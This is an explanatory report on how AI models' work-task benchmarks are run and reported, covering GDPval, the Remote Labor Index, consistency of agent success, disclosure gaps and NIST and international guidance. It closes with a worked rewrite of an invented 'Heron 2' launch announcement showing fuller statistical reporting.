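GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, covers a wider range of jobs. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their work, and other professionals compared a model's result with a human expert's without knowing which was which. According to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, the grading took about an hour per question, and the human experts won only narrowly. When the models lost, the reason was more often bad formatting or a failure to follow instructions exactly than factual errors.

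Kan and colleagues object to choosing fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does, because they expect AI to have most of its effect in a few fields. Their objection matters more to someone tracking the best models than to an employer in government or real estate, two fields that GDPx leaves out.

Expert grading is slow, so it would be useful to predict GDPval scores from benchmarks that are faster to run. Zhu's predictions are good enough for a first guess about a new model, though much of their success comes from telling strong models from weak ones. They are also predictions of scores on a version of GDPval run by Artificial Analysis. METR suspects that scores on that version, like those on SWE-bench Verified, overstate how useful a model is in human workflows.

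The Remote Labor Index is a harder test. Agents attempt whole freelance projects, such as animations, architectural designs and web apps, and human evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept the result as at least equal to a professional's. When the index came out, a month after GDPval, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Scale AI found that 45.6% of failed submissions were below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with cut-off videos or missing source files.

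At almost the same time, models were close to human experts on one test of paid work and far below them on another. The tests differ in the kind of work, the length of the tasks and the rule for success, so a developer who claims that a model matches professionals has to name the test.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports success rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newer models also ran in stronger harnesses, so not all of the increase comes from the models themselves.

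### Success on the same task every time

An average score can also fail to show how consistently an agent solves the same task. Suppose agent A always solves 60 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 40, while agent B has a 70% chance of solving any task on each attempt. B has the higher pass@1, 70% against 60%. But if each agent attempts every task five times, A solves 60 tasks every time, while B does so for about 17 (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168).

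Suppose agent A always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks and fails the rest, while agent B has a 70% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Which agent is more useful depends on how easily someone can check the result. If a program can recognise a correct answer, B can try each task up to five times and solve nearly all of them. If checking takes as long as doing the work, A is better, because its owner can learn which 60 tasks it solves and let it do those unsupervised. A developer who replaced A with B would report a ten-point improvement, but a customer who had automated those 60 tasks would see new failures.

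Real agents have some of B's inconsistency. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran agents repeatedly, two runs of the same agent typically had different outcomes on about 110 of 500 coding tasks. Rabanser and colleagues (2026) study consistency as one part of agent reliability and argue that developers should measure it separately from average success. Measuring it requires running every task several times and reporting the share solved on every attempt as well as pass@1.

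Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a different supplement to benchmarks, called open-world evaluation. Researchers give an agent a long, messy task in the real world and study the record of what it did, including where a person had to step in. This can expose obstacles, such as unclear goals or a website that requires a login, that benchmark designers remove to allow automatic grading. It can also show that an agent is more capable than its benchmark scores suggest, if a tight budget or a faulty grader lowered those scores.

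Open-world evaluations are limited because they cover very few tasks. If an agent succeeds on its only attempt, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 21% to 100%. Such an evaluation can show that a model is able to do a task, but not how often it will succeed or whether it is better than a close competitor.

### Wide gaps and narrow ones

Benchmarks still help predict performance in use. In METR's study, acceptance by maintainers rose along with benchmark scores over the longer run, though from a lower level. All three newer models on the Remote Labor Index did better than every earlier one. In Epoch's October test, the open-weight models, which also trail on Epoch's index, struggled even with the well-defined tasks. A model far ahead of another on many benchmarks is usually the better choice for a buyer.

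Forecasts from benchmark scores fail mostly when models have close scores, as with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on code quality, or Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's tasks. Scores from the buyer's own field can help. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index but three points behind on software benchmarks. A software company that relied on the overall index would have chosen the model with the lower software scores.

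Even a clear lead may make no difference to someone whose work is easy for both models. Claude Fable 5.2 is five points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on the index, but the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judges it not appreciably better for most purposes and recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. This is one experienced user's impression, not a measurement, but it fits what one would expect when both models already do everyday tasks well.

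Studies of real work take too much expert time to simply replace benchmarks. At an hour of expert grading per question, the 2,350 questions needed to settle a two-point gap would take one expert 59 working weeks. Models also change faster than studies can be completed. When METR published its results on patches in March 2026, the newest model in them was about half a year old.

Large differences take far fewer tasks to detect. If two models disagree on 30% of tasks, Miller's formula gives about 75 pass-or-fail tasks as the number needed to detect a gap of 17 points. A company could use public benchmarks to rule out the weak models and then have its staff grade the remaining two or three on 75 of its own tasks. If no clear winner emerges, any difference is probably small enough that the company can choose by price and speed.

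## What a benchmark report should disclose

Besides the scores, a benchmark report should state which versions of the models and benchmarks the developer used, how the developer ran each model, where the baseline came from, and which results are missing from the table. Readers need these facts to judge a claimed improvement, but developers and benchmark makers often leave them out.

### Gaps in current reports

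Bean and colleagues examined papers that introduce new benchmarks. From 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, they kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model narrowed these to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 of them and answered 21 questions about each.

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmark measures, but only 53.4% gave evidence of its construct validity. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The standard for validity evidence was low, and authors could meet it by suggesting that their design captured users' intentions better. The percentages are also approximate, because when experts coded a sample of 46 papers twice, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

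The review ends with eight recommendations for benchmark makers:

1. Define what the benchmark measures and what it leaves out.
2. Keep other skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score.
3. Choose questions that represent the whole range of relevant tasks.
4. If the questions come from an older benchmark, say so and compare results on the two.
5. Test for contamination and keep some questions private.
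6. Report the number of questions and the uncertainty of every main score.
7. Study the models' errors to see whether they come from a lack of the ability in question.
8. Explain why the tasks and the scoring are a good test of that ability.

The third recommendation is easy to neglect when a benchmark reuses an existing exam. Contestants in the AIME mathematics contest can't use calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how well it handles large numbers. Bean and colleagues don't expect any benchmark to meet every recommendation, and suggest that benchmark makers publish the checklist with a reason for each item they skipped.

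Their review covers academic papers, not developers' reports announcing models. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited results from both developers and outside testers. It collected 101,955 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers, and checked whether each record included the basic settings for rerunning the test, such as the temperature and the output token limit.

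At least one of these settings was missing in 96.5% of cases, and the token limit was missing in 95.6%. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, the database had scores from both the model's developer and an outside tester. The outside testers' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, while the developers' records contained none.

That zero probably overstates how much developers withhold. A setting disclosed only in a footnote, like the harness for GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, may be missing from such a database. But readers who compare models on a leaderboard won't see the footnote either.

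For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. In 94 of 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, the scores differed by more than 5%. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the 5% threshold doesn't account for sampling error. On a contest with 30 questions, a difference of two questions exceeds it.

### Official guidance

The US standards agency NIST published a draft of its *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2) in January 2026. The guidance is voluntary, and other institutes were still citing this first draft in July. It asks testers to document what they want to measure and how they will use the result, then to choose benchmarks that fit. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft also recommends reporting standard errors or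 confidence intervals and not generalising results beyond their intended scope. It treats internet access as an especially important setting, because a model might look up the answers.

The draft is more tentative about sharing the evidence behind a score. It tells testers to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", as quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Outsiders need results for each question to make a paired comparison, and transcripts to tell a wrong answer from one the grader failed to read.

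The Princeton researchers asked NIST to add reliability as a separate goal of testing. They run each task five times and want reports to include how much the results vary. They also want NIST to warn that a single run doesn't establish that an agent can do a task reliably.

A benchmark report that uses an AI model as a judge should name the model's exact version and say how often people checked its decisions. In NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), eighteen civil society groups objected that the draft gives too little guidance on testing for discrimination. The letter draws on a test by the National Fair Housing Alliance of whether language models steer homebuyers by race. People who read the raw data from that test found invented facts and faulty prompts that automated scoring had missed. The Alliance also warns that a company may withdraw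 the model used as the judge, which would make the test impossible to repeat.

NIST's draft covers only automated benchmarks and focuses on capabilities. The agency plans guidelines for other types of test. In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about uplift, meaning how much AI increases what its users can do. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US administration's term for AI.)

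The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of testing bodies from ten governments, completed its voluntary guidance, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. It builds on the NIST draft but is more specific about the setup. *Best Practice* recommends that testers record the company that served the model, the model's safeguards and reasoning effort, and the version of the evaluation code. It also recommends recording which settings testers tried and discarded, and whether the model's output mentioned that it was being tested.

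This guidance is for outside testers who use existing benchmarks. It does not cover interpreting results, testing agents or measuring a model's tendency to behave in a certain way, so it gives little help with claims that a new coding agent is better or that a model cheats less than its predecessor.

Appendix 3 of the safety chapter in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers' model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the network's guidance. A result has internal validity if it doesn't come from a flaw in the test, and external validity if it also holds outside the test. Signing the code is voluntary, but it helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The chapter concerns systemic risks from the most advanced models, so it doesn't set a standard of evidence for a launch post claiming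 that a model codes better.

A developer can therefore announce an improvement on eight benchmarks without meeting any of these standards. NIST's draft is the closest fit, but it is voluntary.

### Proposals for better records

Researchers asked for similar disclosures before governments did. In 2024, Biderman and colleagues urged testers to publish their exact prompts, code and model outputs, and not to copy scores from tests run differently. For agents, Zhang and colleagues want reports to describe the harness as well.

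More recent proposals are designed to put this information in a form that software can compare. Reuel and colleagues object to records that contain only a model, a benchmark's name and a score, such as 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH". In their system, the record shows that this is accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as measured by Artificial Analysis, so a reader can see that it isn't comparable with a score on the full MATH benchmark. The system takes information from existing test logs where it can, because earlier documentation schemes relied on forms that few people filled in.

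A single benchmark can contain several tasks with different prompts and graders. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, therefore proposes a separate "evaluation pipeline card" for every scored task. The card identifies the task, the metric and the version of the grading process. It also states which changes require only regrading the old answers and which require new answers from the model. A separate record of each run lists the model's version, the serving details and the results.

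STREAM is a reporting standard for safety-related tests. Readers of such tests may need to judge whether a low score means the model is safe or the tester didn't try hard enough. STREAM covers what to write in a report but, according to Reuel and colleagues' comparison, has no format for the data from individual runs. NIST has also drafted templates for public documents about AI systems (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*).

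### An announcement rewritten

Suppose a developer publishes this invented announcement:

> Heron 2 is our most capable model yet. It beats Heron 1 on all eight leading benchmarks, by an average of 10 points.

The Heron 1 scores come from that model's own launch, when it ran in an older harness with a lower token limit. The developer also ran four other benchmarks and left them out. A fuller report might read:

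> Heron 2 solves more tasks than Heron 1 on five coding benchmarks that guided its development, with an average gain of 6.0 points (95% interval 3.1 to 8.9). On two coding benchmarks that played no part in development, the average gain is 2.5 points (95% interval −1.9 to 6.9), so it is uncertain whether the improvement extends to other coding work. Heron 2 is worse than Heron 1 at following instructions. The developer of both models ran all the tests in October 2026, using the versions heron-1-0912 and heron-2-1003. Both models ran on the same servers at 16-bit precision, with high reasoning effort, a temperature of 1.0 and up to 64,000 output tokens. For agent tasks, both used version 3.2 of the developer's harness, with 100 turns and no internet access. Scores are averages over three attempts at each question. The developer tried twelve benchmarks in total and used eight of them to choose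 the final version of Heron 2. The intervals come from paired comparisons and allow for the chance that a different set of similar questions would have given different results. The prompts, grading code, transcripts and results for each question are public, except for the private code-review tasks.

The report would include this table, with scores in percent:

| Benchmark and version | Questions | Heron 1 at launch | Heron 1 rerun | Heron 2 | Gain over rerun (95% interval) |
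|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python bug fixing 2.1 | 500 | 60 | 66 | 71 | +5 (0.9 to 9.1) |
| Command-line tasks 1.3 | 200 | 41 | 49 | 56 | +7 (0.1 to 13.9) |
| Contest programming 6 | 300 | 50 | 55 | 62 | +7 (1.4 to 12.6) |
| Code completion 1.0 | 400 | 69 | 72 | 76 | +4 (−0.3 to 8.3) |
| Web development 1.2 | 100 | 38 | 45 | 52 | +7 (−2.8 to 16.8) |
| Contest mathematics 2026 | 100 | 70 | 78 | 81 | +3 (−4.9 to 10.9) |
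| Science questions 2.0 | 200 | 68 | 73 | 75 | +2 (−4.1 to 8.1) |
| General knowledge 3.0 | 1,000 | 80 | 82 | 83 | +1 (−1.4 to 3.4) |
| Java bug fixing 1.0 (held out) | 300 | – | 58 | 60 | +2 (−3.6 to 7.6) |
| Code review 1.1 (held out, private) | 200 | – | 47 | 50 | +3 (−3.9 to 9.9) |
| Long documents 1.4 (held out) | 200 | – | 71 | 67 | −4 (−10.4 to 2.4) |
| Following instructions 2.2 (held out) | 500 | – | 84 | 78 | −6 (−9.4 to −2.6) |

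Rerunning Heron 1 in the new setup makes the biggest difference, cutting the average gain on the eight announced benchmarks from 10 points to 4.5. Including the four omitted benchmarks lowers the average gain further, to 2.6 points.

Three of the coding gains are significant individually, but none remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for twelve tests. The drop in instruction following is still significant after the correction. The case for better coding therefore depends on the average over five benchmarks, which may overstate the gain because the developer used scores on those benchmarks to choose the final version. For this reason, the report gives the held-out results separately.

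Readers also need to know what an interval covers. An interval for a model's score on the benchmark's exact questions would be narrower than one for its score on similar questions, a distinction NIST makes in AI 800-3. The Canadian AI Safety Institute wants almost every evaluation to include intervals. Its paper *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 correctly may not be better.

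Separate intervals can overlap even when a paired comparison shows a significant gain. For Python bug fixing, the separate intervals would be about 62% to 70% for Heron 1 and 67% to 75% for Heron 2.

The rewritten report still relies on the developer's word that it tried no other benchmarks. Publishing a list of benchmarks and a planned analysis before testing would make that claim easier to check. Medical researchers routinely publish such plans, but none of the 635 benchmarks in Reuel and colleagues' database had a link to one.

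### Objections to fuller disclosure

Fuller testing requires more model answers. The original announcement required 2,800 answers from Heron 2, with one attempt per question. The rewritten report requires 24,000, because it covers 4,000 questions, two models and three attempts. This is a burden for a small university group, and the network's guidance includes no advice on what to prioritise when testers can't do everything.

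Much of the disclosure, however, costs almost nothing. Testing software can record the model version, the token limit and the harness automatically, and a developer already knows which benchmarks it ran. If money is short, the developer could make only one attempt per question, which would reduce the total to 8,000 answers and still keep the rerun baseline and the omitted benchmarks. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's evaluation institute suggests starting with the decision a test will inform and running a light version first.

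Some details are dangerous to publish. A test of whether a model can help make weapons may contain instructions for making them, and a full report on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) would help people misuse the model. ISED recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the model's developer. The public version can still explain how the testers built and checked the dataset, and include harmless examples.

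Commercial secrecy is a weaker excuse for withholding details. A developer that keeps its harness private can say so and add a result from a public harness. It can also disclose the token limit, the number of attempts and the source of the baseline without revealing how the harness works.

A fixed set of rules can favour some models over others, as a single prompt or harness does. Under the network's guidance, testers should therefore grade every model's answers the same way, but may adapt the prompts and settings if they want to know what each model can do at its best.

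The guidance suggests tuning the settings on 70% to 80% of the questions and computing the final score on the rest, so that the settings aren't fitted to the test. On a benchmark with 500 questions, that leaves 100 to 150 for the final score. For a model that scores 70%, the standard error rises from 2.0 points to between 3.7 and 4.6, which is too large to distinguish models with similar scores. The guidance calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of tuning questions matters more. A tester with 500 questions could therefore tune on 50 and keep 450 for the final score.

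Developers might also fill in every field of a form without improving their testing. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their completeness score measures whether documentation exists, not whether the methods are rigorous. ISED warns that overly rigid rules can encourage gaming.

Even so, a completed form gives critics something to check. If the reinforcement-learning papers with weak baselines had reported their prompts and token limits, for example, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu could more easily have found out why those baselines were low. Forms help most when they require specific facts that a critic could show to be false, such as "Heron 1 ran in harness version 3.2 with 100 turns", rather than general assurances such as "we followed best practice".

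### Leaked questions and NIST's blind tests

The hardest tradeoff in disclosure is that publishing transcripts and results for each question helps outsiders find errors, but contaminates the test if future models train on the questions. ISED says that holding back a few questions isn't enough, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar training data. It concludes that testers would have to withhold a large part of the test to reduce the risk substantially, and suggests that impartial outside bodies keep the private questions.

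NIST began the AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026. The programme grades models on exclusive data, Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Participation is voluntary and open to any model that meets the technical requirements, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme will expand in four phases, starting with a small number of models and tasks.

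NIST doesn't sell models, so it has less reason than a developer to choose favourable questions or hide poor results. But outsiders can't easily check its private tests, and the tests become less secret with use.

*NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the programme's first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST cautions against reading too much into early results because the programme has few datasets and tasks so far. The developer of Heron 2 could use the programme to check a claim about genomics, but would need to find a blind test of coding elsewhere.
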